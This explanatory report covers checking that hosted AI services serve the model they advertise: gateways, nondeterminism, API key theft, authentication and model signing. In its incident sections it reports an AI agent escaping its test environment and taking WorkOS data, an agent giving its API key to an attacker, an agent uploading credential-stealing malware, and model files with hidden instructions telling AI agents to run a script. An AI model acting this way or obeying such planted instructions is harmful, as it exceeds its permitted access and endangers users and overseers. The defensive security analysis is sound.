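# Assuring that AI services and APIs are what they claim to be: access, model integrity and monitoring

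## What a customer relies on when calling a hosted AI model

Most companies that use a large language model have their software send text over the internet to another company's computers, which run the model and send text back. The software does this through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format for one program's requests to another. The endpoint is the network address that receives those requests. The model maker is the organisation that trained the model, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Moonshot, and the host is the company whose computers run it. The maker and host are often different companies. For example, customers can reach Claude models through Anthropic's own API, Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Vertex AI, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. The provider is whoever sells the customer access, which may be the maker, a host or a firm in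 between.

The customer pays for a particular model run in a particular way, but gets back text that many models could have written. Asking the model for its name does not reliably identify it, because whoever controls the hidden instructions in front of a prompt can dictate the answer. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) left that question out of its tests for this reason.

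### The path of a request

A retailer whose support software answers shoppers' refund requests, for example, may buy access to a model through a gateway, a service that passes requests to several providers through one interface.

| Step | Who is in charge | What the retailer can see | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application and client library | The retailer, running code that others wrote | Everything, if it inspects the code | A tampered library copies keys and prompts |
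| Gateway, if there is one | The gateway company | Its documentation, its bill, and what it reports about routing | It picks another model, drops part of the conversation or overcharges |
| Host | The maker, a cloud company or a specialist firm | Documentation and status notices | Wrong settings, faulty software, stored data |
| Weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) | Whoever loaded them onto the host's machines | Nothing directly | An altered, outdated or different model |

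The client library is ready-made code that turns the retailer's instruction into a well-formed request. Its base URL setting determines where the request goes. A code sample from Helicone, a gateway company, sends OpenAI requests through Helicone first by changing only the base URL and adding one line of credentials.

The library also attaches an API key, a long secret string that identifies the account to charge. The key is a bearer credential, so anyone who holds it can use it. In its *API Overview*, OpenAI tells developers to keep keys out of browsers and apps, and offers short-lived access tokens as an alternative. The key lets the provider recognise the retailer but gives the retailer no information about the model.

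Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption behind the padlock in a web browser, protects data as it crosses the network. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026), the current standard, sets out what the connection should guarantee even if an attacker controls the whole network. The server must prove its identity, and the client can optionally do the same. Only the two ends can read the data, and nobody can change it unnoticed. The server usually proves its identity by presenting a certificate for its name and signing the opening exchange with the matching private key. The retailer therefore knows that it reached the server it named, but TLS does not verify which model is running behind that server.

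When the retailer goes through a gateway, its encrypted connection ends there. The gateway decrypts and reads the request, then opens a second connection to a host, usually with its own key. The retailer can verify only the first connection. OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* describes how one such gateway chooses a host. It weighs price, speed, error rates and the quality of tool calls (structured requests by the model for software to run a named function), then picks at random, with better hosts more likely to be chosen. By default, the gateway tries another host if one fails, hosts may store user data and train on it, and a host that does not support some of the request's settings may still receive the request and ignore them.

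Customers can tighten each of these. Nous Research's *Provider Routing* gives a sample configuration that permits only OpenAI to serve an OpenAI model, with the comment "never let a reseller serve this one". The gateway carries out that instruction, so the setting helps only if the gateway's operator is honest. OpenRouter publishes its rules, but shadow APIs, unofficial services that resell a named model on their own credentials, do not document their upstream route.

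A response comes with little evidence of which model produced it. The response headers that OpenAI lists give the organisation, the processing time, the remaining allowance and a request ID for use with the support team. The openai-version header gives the version of the API format, currently 2020-10-01, not the version of the model. Responses usually include a model name, but any server on the way back can rewrite it.

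### From prompt to answer

The host reformats the shopper's message before passing it to the model. First, a chat template, which is formatting code specific to the model, joins the conversation into one text, with special markers where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The text starts with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the retailer and possibly hidden ones from a gateway or the host. A tokenizer then cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks.

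The model uses this sequence to score every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, as a candidate for the next position. Software converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one. A token with score z has probability exp(z/T) divided by the sum of exp(z/T) over the whole vocabulary, where T is a setting called temperature.

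*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) uses a toy refund case with four candidates, scored 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, to show how temperature changes the odds.

| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate case | Ask for clarification | Deny request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 64% | 20% | 14% | 2% |
| 2 | 45% | 25% | 21% | 8% |

The software then draws a random number to choose among them. At temperature 1, the retailer's system would look up the order in about 64 runs out of 100 and escalate the case in about 20. At temperature 0, the software skips the draw and takes the top candidate. Another setting, top-p, limits the draw to the smallest set of top candidates whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p at 0.8 and temperature at 1, the first two candidates remain. Their probabilities add up to about 0.84 and are rescaled to about 0.76 and 0.24.

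A log probability is the natural logarithm of one of these probabilities. At temperature 1, it is about −0.45 for looking up the order and about −4 for denying the request. Some APIs return log probabilities for the most likely candidates at each position, and OpenAI returns up to 20. They are useful for testing an endpoint because a slightly altered model tends to produce slightly different log probabilities even where it would pick the same token.

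Model makers have been withdrawing sampling settings such as temperature and top-p. Claude 5 Sonnet no longer supports either, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, and neither does Claude Opus 4.7. OpenRouter ignores these settings if a customer sends them, but a developer reported in *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?* that, according to Anthropic's migration guide, non-default values now produce an error. OpenAI's reasoning models generally don't allow sampling settings either, as a contributor to the company's developer forum found in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*. Customers of these models cannot set the temperature to 0, so any test has to work with random samples.

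Hosts can also serve the same model's weights at different numerical precision. Most models today use 16 bits for each number in training and in service. Quantization means storing weights or doing arithmetic at lower precision, often eight or four bits, to save memory and cost. A model of 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits and 35 at four, so hosts have a strong commercial reason to quantize. OpenRouter warns that quantized models may do worse on some prompts and lets customers filter hosts by precision, but one of the twelve values on its list is "unknown". Copies of the same openly published model perform differently from host to host, and *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) finds the gaps consistent with differences in chat templates, quantization and serving software.

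### Why an honest service varies

Random sampling is the obvious reason the same prompt gets different answers, and the easier one to remove, since a program that starts its random number generator from the same seed draws the same numbers again. But answers vary even at temperature 0, which turns off random sampling. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that an open model, Qwen3-235B, gave 80 distinct answers when asked to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens; then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

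The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. With three significant digits, 1230 + 4 rounds back to 1230, and adding another 4 leaves it there. Adding the two fours first gives 1238, which rounds to 1240. A model's calculation contains enormous numbers of such sums, and when two candidate tokens are nearly tied, a difference in the last digit can change which one the model picks. The model then generates every later token from different text.

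The retailer's answer can depend on how busy the server was. To use their chips efficiently, hosts process many customers' requests together in a batch, and the software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes. *LLM-42* (2026) also explains that a request may share a batch with different requests from one run to the next, which changes the order of addition. Thinking Machines Lab showed that another common explanation, that a graphics chip's many parallel units finish in unpredictable order, is mostly wrong for language models. It found that the same multiplication on the same chip gave identical results 1,000 times in a row.

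Hardware can also affect a model's answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that results in bf16, a common 16-bit number format, are highly sensitive to the type of chip, the number of chips sharing the work, and the batch size. An honest host that moves a model to newer machines may therefore change some answers without changing the weights.

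Hosts could remove the batch effect. When Thinking Machines Lab switched to software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers matched. The software is slower, though. In a separate trial with a smaller model, it took 42 seconds to do a job that took 26 by default. Serving frameworks have begun to adopt the method, according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) still treats batch-dependent answers as normal when running models in November 2026.

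One mismatched answer is therefore no evidence of substitution. But the noise is limited. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* describes thousands of fixed-seed completions from OpenAI's API in which divergences were sparse and clustered at a few token positions. A tester who can compare many answers with outputs from a trusted copy of the model therefore has some basis for detecting substitution.

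### What "behaves as documented" means

A customer can hold an endpoint only to what its provider has stated. In practice the documentation amounts to eight promises.

- Model identity and version: the name in the request leads to the model of that name. Names can be looser than they look. In OpenAI's *Changelog*, gpt-5.6 is an alias that routes requests to gpt-5.6-sol. A snapshot, a dated and fixed version such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, is a firmer commitment, and OpenAI advises customers to pin versions and run their own tests.
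- Precision: the host runs the weights at the stated number of bits.
- Context length: the model takes in and returns as much text as advertised. AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7* gives a window of one million tokens and a maximum output of 128,000. A gateway may set a lower limit of its own and drop the start of a long conversation without notice.
- Tool-call format: requests to run a function arrive in the agreed structure, so that the customer's software can read them.
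- Safety behaviour: the service refuses or filters what its provider says it will. Some safeguards sit in the serving software, outside the weights, so the right weights alone do not guarantee them.
- Data handling: prompts stay in the stated region, for the stated time, with the stated limits on training. OpenRouter describes its own labels for hosts' policies as its best knowledge and not a definitive source.
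- Billing: the charge equals uncached input, cached input and output tokens, each multiplied by its published price. The provider usually does the counting. Claude Opus 4.7 hides its reasoning text by default, which leaves the customer unable to recount that part.
- Availability: the service stays up, within stated rate limits, until a stated date. AWS undertakes to keep Opus 4.7 until at least 16 April 2027.

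Some of these promises are much easier for an outsider to check than others. A customer can test the context length in minutes by planting a fact at the beginning of a long prompt and asking about it, but can't tell from any answer whether the host has kept a copy of the prompt. A customer may also be surprised by a service that matches its documentation, as when OpenRouter's default settings route a request to a host that runs the model at four-bit precision.

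### Attackers, dishonest intermediaries and mistakes

An outside attacker can steal a key, alter a model file or insert code into a library, causing the provider to break promises it intends to keep. The customer and provider both want to prevent this, and they can restrict credentials, sign files and compare what they run with what the author published.

A dishonest intermediary can profit by answering with a cheaper model under the advertised name, which is called model substitution, or by inflating the bill. It also controls the evidence a customer would check, including the model name in the response and the token count, and it can send anything that looks like a test to the real model. Checks therefore have to look like ordinary traffic or rely on something the intermediary cannot forge.

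Honest mistakes can look the same to customers as deliberate changes. In August and September 2025, three faults degraded Claude's answers, one of them by sending requests to servers with the wrong configuration. The reports looked like "random, inconsistent degradation" even to Anthropic's own engineers. A provider that has made an honest mistake has good reason to cooperate, so open test suites and continuous measurement work well, and keeping the test prompts secret matters much less. These tests can still miss rare faults, because a fault that affects one request in a hundred barely changes an average score.

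A customer who sees only worse answers cannot tell which of the three causes is responsible. They have to ask separately who may call the endpoint and who is answering, what model that party is serving and with what software and settings, and whether the same request will reach the same system next month.

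## Stolen keys and open endpoints: how access is authenticated

A thief who copies an API key can run expensive models on the owner's account. Security researchers call this LLMjacking. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that Google and its incident-response arm Mandiant found fraudulent charges exceeding $100,000 in a single day in some cases. The victims included banks, retailers, and technology and transport companies.

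Thieves can sell stolen access as well as use it. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets for these credentials, and Techzine reports that one marketplace, silver.inc, sold access at 40 to 60% below the official price. Some of the shadow APIs that resell well-known models also run on stolen keys. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, handled cases in which attackers connected exposed credentials to a resale service within minutes. The charges reached nearly $1 million before the victims contained the theft.

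### The breaches of autumn 2026

Many developers keep their keys in environment variables, settings that a hosting platform stores and passes to a program when it starts. An attacker who breaks into one platform may therefore get the keys of many customers. In *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms*, Read and McCarthy (2026), of the cloud security company Wiz, list nine such platforms that disclosed incidents in October, and they added three more in the first days of November. They found no single flaw behind the breaches. Fireworks AI, Zeabur and Lightning AI blamed stolen credentials, Railway its build system, and Warp an outside vendor. But all the public accounts describe attackers who searched for stored environment variables, especially those that gave access to AI models.

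Northflank, which hosts applications and databases, is a typical case. On 30 October it told customers to assume that attackers had decrypted all their environment variables and to replace every key. Customers had already reported unauthorised use of AI keys they kept there, according to Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026). The company's engineers reviewed a threat alert within a minute and changed the network rules 19 minutes after the alert, but this could not recover keys the attackers had already copied. Two days later, Northflank had still not disclosed how the attackers got in or how many customers they affected.

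Even less is known about Trigger.dev, whose incident became public on 1 November. The company had released no technical details when Read and McCarthy added it to their list the next day.

The breach at WorkOS, which sells login systems to software companies, was a failure of authentication but not LLMjacking. Arghire (2026) grouped it with the other two in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, a 4 November article about hackers harvesting AI access tokens. Two days later, WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* attributed the breach to a security researcher's AI agent that had escaped its test environment. The agent found an internal tool open to the internet and got in with a predictable credential meant for software development. It took contact details, account histories and excerpts of support conversations, but no AI tokens.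 The researcher came forward and deleted the data.

Lin, writing for the cloud platform Zeabur, describes a breach on 27 August that began with a flaw in one customer's public service. From there the attacker reached the shared cluster's internal network, the platform accounts, Zeabur's AWS account and then the production database, which held customers' API keys. Customers lost money to unauthorised use of those keys, and the founder promised compensation, according to OECD's *Zeabur Cloud Platform Breach Exposes AI Service API Keys, Causes User Losses* (2026). Zeabur disclosed another incident in October and then announced that it would shut down.

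Read and McCarthy also traced what happened to two corporate keys after one of the platform breaches. Within 30 minutes of the reported theft, someone using a home internet address tested keys from several organisations in a one-minute sweep. The test failed with Claude Fable 5.1 and then succeeded with Opus 5.5. For the next few days, each key received only 14 to 120 calls a day, apparently to check that it still worked.

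On the fourth day, the traffic on one key changed as the thief tried models from many makers one by one and looked up the account's quotas. The thief then made about 800,000 calls to Amazon Bedrock in 30 hours, until the key stopped working. About 90% of the calls succeeded. Bot Mutiny, citing BleepingComputer, puts the total for the two cases at about 2.5 million calls and $100,000 of usage.

A victim who normally uses a lot of AI may not notice such traffic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had an API key stolen in March 2026 (METR, 2026). One of its researchers had put a dashboard for AI agents on a personal cloud server behind a Google login, but a flaw in the AI-written code silently turned the login off. The attacker asked an agent for its API key, and the agent gave it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits that the model's developer had given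 METR for free. METR's staff were used to heavy traffic and odd error messages, and they received no bill that might have alerted them. The developer also offered no way to set a spending limit on that kind of key.

### Endpoints that ask for no key

Some operators leave their endpoints open to the whole internet. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints in September 2026. Only 2% had an HTTP authentication gate, which refuses any request that comes without credentials.

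Some of the other 98% may still refuse a stranger's prompt, because a server without such a gate may have a login page or check for a key only when someone calls the model. An open port also shows only that a stranger could try to connect, not that anyone did harm. Mysterium sells privacy software, so it gains from publicity about insecure systems.

Totals also depend heavily on what the scanner counts. Censys, a company that maps the internet, found more than 294,000 public addresses running any of 43 AI tools, up from about 183,000 in October 2025, according to eSecurity Planet's *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%*.

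Two other studies come closer to measuring real access. The security company Intruder sent the word "Hello" to more than 5,000 servers running Ollama, a program for running open models on one's own machine. About 31% answered without requiring authentication. In a scan on 10 November 2026, the security company Rapid7 found signs of outside access on 4,209 of 7,675 open Ollama servers, or 55% (Cornelißen, 2026, *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*). The signs were entries in the servers' model lists. On 3,091 servers, for example, strangers had left marker names such as "zzvitals-beacon".

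Ollama accepts connections only from its own machine by default, but its local API requires no login. If an owner opens the port to the internet, anyone can use, load, copy or create models. A stranger could then harm the owner's customers by putting a different model under a name that their software already calls.

### Attacks on gateways

A company that uses several providers often runs its own gateway, which holds the keys to all of them. Microsoft (2026) described three attacks on AI systems like these in August. The best-documented attack involved LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway. Microsoft believes the attackers probably combined two known flaws, one that let a logged-in user run commands and another that weakened the login check.

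Once inside, they took provider keys, the master key and the database's address and password from the gateway's environment variables. They used the password to copy the tables of models and virtual keys, the substitute keys that a gateway issues to a company's own teams. They also left themselves a way back in and installed software to mine cryptocurrency.

The second target was RAGFlow, which uses a company's documents to answer questions. The attackers changed it to send them each new provider key as a user entered it. In the third case, the attackers probably bypassed the login of Kestra, which automates sequences of tasks, and then searched neighbouring programs for secrets and mined cryptocurrency. Microsoft does not estimate how common such attacks are.

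Attackers can access some gateways without sophisticated methods. Wiz found that 294 of 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the open internet accepted the example administrator key, "sk-1234", according to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026).

### Static keys and short-lived credentials

Suppose the retailer's refund software runs on a hosting platform and uses a static key to call a model. An employee creates the key on the provider's website and pastes it into the platform's settings. The software sends the key with every request until someone revokes it, possibly years later. The provider can tell that the caller has the key, but not which program is calling.

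The alternative is to identify the program itself, which engineers call a workload, and give it a credential that soon expires. OpenID Connect, a standard format for signed identity statements, allows this even when the platform and the provider are different companies. The process, called federation, has five steps.

1. The retailer tells the provider which platform to trust and which of its workloads may call which models.
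2. When the refund software starts, it asks the platform for an identity token. This is a short statement, signed by the platform, that names the platform, the workload, the intended recipient and an expiry time.
3. The software sends the identity token to the provider's token service.
4. The token service checks the signature with the platform's public key, compares the names with the retailer's rule, and returns an access token that typically lasts about an hour.
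5. The software calls the model with the access token and fetches a new one before the old one expires.

The retailer's settings no longer contain a reusable secret, so a thief who copies the environment variables gets no usable credential. But the provider relies on the platform to identify the workload requesting access, so an attacker who controls the platform's identity system can request tokens as the refund software.

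Cloud roles work in a similar way inside a single cloud. A role is a named set of permissions. The cloud company gives temporary credentials to the machines the customer has assigned to that role. The cloud company can already identify the machine requesting credentials, so the customer does not have to set up trust with an outside platform.

Mutual TLS also authenticates the client when it connects. Like the server, the client proves its identity with a certificate and a private key. The key never crosses the network, so someone who reads logged requests cannot copy it, although someone who breaks into the client's machine might. A token service can also tie an access token to the certificate, so that a copied token is useless without the private key. Mutual TLS suits connections where one company controls both ends, such as those between the retailer's software and its own gateway. If the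 gateway belongs to another company, the certificate identifies the retailer only to the gateway.

Authentication options vary by provider. OpenAI and Anthropic accept API keys on their own services, and OpenAI also offers short-lived tokens. A customer who reaches Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Vertex AI can use that cloud's credentials instead. Bedrock accepts temporary credentials from an AWS role and its own long-lived or short-lived API keys. Azure accepts a key or a token from Entra, Microsoft's identity service. Google accepts a key on its Gemini API for developers and cloud access tokens on Vertex AI. Microsoft advises Azure customers to give AI agents short-lived tokens with narrow permissions and to place supporting services on private networks. Static keys remain attractive because a developer can paste one in and start work, while federation requires someone to set up trust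 rules first.

### What a thief can do with each

The traffic Read and McCarthy recorded gives a way to compare the two. The thief made 800,000 calls in 30 hours, or about 27,000 an hour. Across both their cases, a call cost about four cents on average, so the 800,000 would have cost about $32,000. The table assumes that the thief copies a newly issued token and that the provider enforces no other limit.

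| | Static key | One-hour token, copied | One-hour token, thief still on the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 30 minutes after the theft | Works | Works | Works |
| Checks over the next four days | Work | Fail | Work, with new tokens |
| 30 hours of heavy use from the fourth day | 800,000 calls, about $32,000 | None | 800,000 calls, about $32,000 |
| Heavy use from the first minute | Continues until the owner revokes the key | About 27,000 calls, about $1,100 | Continues until the owner removes the thief |

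A one-hour token would have stopped the thief in the recorded case, who waited four days. A faster thief could still do about $1,100 of damage, and more if the account's quota allowed a higher rate. Resale services that start using a credential within minutes would lose most, but not all, of its value.

The last column matters because attackers often stay on a machine after breaking into it. The METR attacker added their own login key to the researcher's server, and the attackers in Microsoft's LiteLLM case did much the same. Anyone who controls the machine can request new tokens just as the legitimate software does, so short-lived tokens help most against someone who has copied a secret and left.

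### Limits, alerts and replacement

Narrower permissions could also have limited the recorded theft. The stolen key's policy allowed requests to any of Amazon's regions, and the thief spread the calls so widely that Bedrock throttled only about 6% of them. A policy that permitted one model in one region would have blocked the search through other makers' models and confined the traffic to one region's quota.

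A key's permissions can also widen after it is issued. Google long treated certain cloud keys as safe to publish in website code, but researchers discovered that these old keys had also gained access to Gemini, according to OECD's *Exposed Google API Keys Enable Unauthorized Access to Gemini AI and Data* (2026). Thousands of organisations were at risk, including Google. Customers therefore need to review what their old keys can do, particularly when a provider adds a service.

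A hard spending limit caps the loss however the thief got in. The small team in TechSpot's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* was charged the $82,000 in two days, and one of the developers argued that cloud companies should automatically stop or verify charges when usage becomes abnormal. But a hard limit also stops the customer's own service, so a retailer might prefer an alert at twice its normal spending and a cut-off well above its busiest day. Unit 42 warns that attackers with a stolen administrator account can also remove billing limits, turn off alerts and create new keys.

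Accepting a key only from listed network addresses would probably have stopped the theft that Read and McCarthy followed. The legitimate traffic on those keys had come mostly from the breached vendor's infrastructure, while the thief called from a home connection and a commercial hosting address. This restriction would not stop an attacker who works from inside the customer's own gateway.

Alerts based only on volume would have missed the first four days of that theft, when the thief made at most 120 calls a day on each key. A new address, or one call to each of a dozen models, would have been a better warning. But alerts have to be few enough for people to read. After its theft, METR worked to remove noisy alerts and added spending alerts wherever its keys allowed them. At WorkOS, an employee noticed unusual usage five days after the first intrusion, after the agent had finished its bulk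 download.

Leak scanners search code and public files for strings that look like keys, so that the owner or provider can revoke them. This works for keys published by mistake, if the scanner finds them before thieves do. Scanners could not have detected the theft at Northflank, where the attackers took keys from private storage.

Regularly replacing keys, known as rotation, limits how long a stolen key works, but only if the owner also revokes the old one. A leaked LiteLLM master key that nobody had revoked helped attackers publish a malicious version of the software, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). After a breach, a new key can also be stolen if the victim enters it before cleaning the compromised program, as would have happened in the RAGFlow attack. Microsoft recommends that companies keep provider keys in a managed secret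 store instead of environment variables, and give each team a virtual key with its own spending limit.

### What a valid login leaves open

None of these credentials depends on the model's weights, so a host can accept a valid one-hour token over mutual TLS and still answer from a smaller model than the one it advertises.

An intruder can exploit the same gap. LiteLLM gateways hold the settings that determine which model receives each request, so an attacker who controlled one could redirect the retailer's traffic while every login still succeeded. Microsoft does not report that the attackers in its case did this. To detect a changed model, the retailer or its host needs a reference to compare it with. Whoever runs the machines can start by comparing the model files.

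## Checking model files before they are served: signatures and inventories

To serve a model, a host must first load a folder of files. For a large open model, these include a tokenizer, a chat template, a configuration file that describes the network, and several weights files of many gigabytes each. If the retailer runs such a model itself and downloads the folder from a hub, a website where people share models, it needs to know whether these are the files the model maker released.

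In the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), Mihai Maruseac points out that nobody can tell from the weights alone whether a model is malicious. Maruseac leads the AI working group at OpenSSF, which has published a standard way to sign models. A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved a file and that the file has not changed since.

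### Signing and verifying

The OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) standard covers a model's whole folder with one signature (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). It accepts several kinds of key, but the project recommends Sigstore, a signing service that lets model makers sign without storing a long-lived key.

1. The signing tool computes a hash of every file. A hash is a short code calculated from the file's contents. SHA-256, the usual method, always produces 256 bits, and nobody knows how to make a second file with the same hash.
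2. The tool lists each file's path and hash in a manifest.
3. The maker logs in with an existing account, such as one at Google or GitHub. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a new key to that account and soon expires. The tool signs the manifest with the key.
4. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a transparency log, a public list that accepts new entries but never deletes old ones. The tool saves the signature and a proof of the log entry in a separate file beside the model.
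5. Before loading the model, the retailer's tool checks the signature, the signer's account and the log proof. It then computes every hash again and compares the results with the manifest.

The log proof lets the retailer verify the signature long after the certificate has expired. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* says the log also makes it hard for a rogue employee to secretly release a model in the company's name. This works only if someone at the company reads the log, and Red Hat's *Model Transparency* tells signers to watch it for entries under their own identity.

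The table shows what happens to the SHA-256 hashes of a toy model with three files when someone changes a single byte. It gives the first eight characters of each hash.

| File | Original contents | Hash in the signed manifest | Contents after tampering | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| config | abc | ba7816bf | abc | ba7816bf |
| weights-1 | hello | 2cf24dba | Hello | 185f8db3 |
| weights-2 | world | 486ea462 | world | 486ea462 |

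The attacker has changed one letter of weights-1, so verification fails because the file's hash no longer matches the one in the manifest. If the attacker also puts the new hash in the manifest, the signature no longer matches. The attacker could sign the new manifest from another account, but verification would still fail if the retailer had told the tool whose signature to expect. The retailer therefore has to learn the right account from somewhere other than the downloaded folder.

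The retailer also depends on the verification tool. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, version 1.0 of the command-line tool reported success even when verification had failed. Version 1.0.1 fixed the fault.

### Who signs, and who checks

Google launched the first stable version of the signing software in April 2025 with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer (Google, 2025). Version 1.1, released in October, added support for keys kept on security devices. In July 2026, Maruseac said that version 1.2 would come soon. Version 2 is planned to let one file hold several signed statements, such as a test result and a record that one model is a quantized copy of another.

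Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. It signs with its own certificate instead of a Sigstore account. The catalogue includes models from other makers, such as Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature on that copy shows that NVIDIA published the files but not that they match Meta's release, so customers have to rely on NVIDIA for that or compare the files separately.

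OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype for Google's hub, Kaggle. It signs each model during upload, using the uploader's identity on the hub, which makes signing almost effortless for publishers. But because the hub confirms that identity, someone who took control of the hub could sign as any of its users, and the only visible trace might be in the log. IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore, though IBM's *Signature verification* still calls the feature experimental.

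Maruseac named NVIDIA and Kaggle as adopters and said that model hubs and software frameworks in general had yet to follow. He did not name Hugging Face, which hosts more than three million public models. In June 2026, Hugging Face let publishers upload from automated build systems without a stored token, according to its *Changelog*. This makes it harder to steal a publisher's access but doesn't give the downloader a signature to check. Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that AI agents hacked Hugging Face earlier in 2026. A publisher's signature would let users detect files that an intruder had altered on the hub.

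Signature checking lags behind signing. NVIDIA's serving software automatically compares downloaded files with stored checksums, but customers have to verify the signature themselves by running the commands in NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) describes the same gap in KServe, a widely used program for running models on clusters of machines. When KServe downloads a model from ordinary cloud storage, it serves the files without checking them.

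Kliukovkin has proposed adding a check at that point and measured how much time the hashing would add. Computing the hash during a 140-gigabyte download added less than 0.1% to the time. Reading the files again afterwards to hash them raised the total from 37 minutes to 57. The added time is therefore no reason to skip the check if the software computes the hash during the download.

### Files that can run code

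Some model files can run malicious code on the computer that opens them. Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, stores instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can include a call to any function. An attacker can use such a call to download and start a program. PyTorch, a widely used AI framework, relies on pickle to load models, so just opening a downloaded file may run the attacker's code.

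Hugging Face developed safetensors in 2022, and it became the default alternative to pickle a year later, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). A safetensors file begins with a header that lists the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights, and the rest of the file is the numbers themselves. The format cannot name a function to call, so the loading software simply copies the numbers into memory.

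Other files in the same folder can still contain code. On 24 November 2026, an AI agent uploaded a fake Llama model whose configuration file pointed to a Python program that stole credentials, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). If the user had allowed the model's own code to run, the program ran before any weights loaded. The agent became the first victim when it tested the upload and published its own API key and database password. Hugging Face gave no warning about a second upload, which contained no weights. It disabled all 13 repositories involved that day, and JFrog, the security company that found them, saw no sign of other victims.

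GGUF, a popular format for running models on personal computers, keeps the chat template in the same file as the weights. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five with malicious GGUF files. Two had a Windows trojan hidden after the weights. The attacker later changed the chat template so that the model would print a command to unpack the trojan. The other three contained hidden instructions for AI agents to download and run a script.

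The five had 2,428 downloads in total, although a download does not mean that the malware ran. Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found one of the files still available from Ollama. It identified the copy by its SHA-256 hash, without downloading the model.

Counts of dangerous models vary widely because researchers count different things. JFrog (2026) reported 495 malicious models on Hugging Face in its annual review, which also put the hub's new uploads at 1.4 million, according to CIO&Leader. If all 495 were new, that would be about one in 2,800 uploads. JFrog sells tools that scan for such files. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) started with 16,977 models that a scanner had flagged as unsafe. A model can be flagged just for using a risky format. For example, a sentiment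 classifier with more than 655,000 downloads was on the list because it loads through pickle.

Public code on GitHub referred to 3,757 of those flagged models. Nguyen and colleagues analysed the recurring ways developers loaded them and found no code that checked where a model came from.

If users had checked for Meta's identity, a signature would have exposed the fake Llama as someone else's work. It would not have helped against an unknown publisher, who can also sign malware. The signature also has to cover every file that affects the model's behaviour. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and supporting code that works when the publisher signs only the weights, and finds that signing and checking the whole bundle prevents it. OMS can cover the whole folder, but since version 1.1 users have been able to tell the tool to ignore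 unsigned files, which could lead them to miss a malicious program added to the folder.

### Inventories of models and their ingredients

A signed manifest lists files but doesn't record where the model came from. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory that can record the model's version, licence, base model, training data and known limitations. CycloneDX and SPDX, two standard formats for listing software components, now have fields for this information.

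The demand comes mainly from organisations that reuse models. Their lawyers need to know the licence, and their compliance staff need records for audits. Security teams want to trace a problem through everything built on a faulty component. Maruseac gives the example of a company that has to withdraw a dataset and find every model in production that was trained on it.

Real inventories would often be too incomplete for this. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an open-source tool to generate CycloneDX inventories for 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads. The tool collects whatever a model's page and files disclose.

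| Information | Share of inventories that include it |
|---|---|
| Model name and version | 100% |
| Licence | 73% |
| Link to a source-code repository | 59% |
| Datasets | 39% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Safety risk assessment | 10% |
| Description with real content | 0.2% |
| Intended use | 0% |

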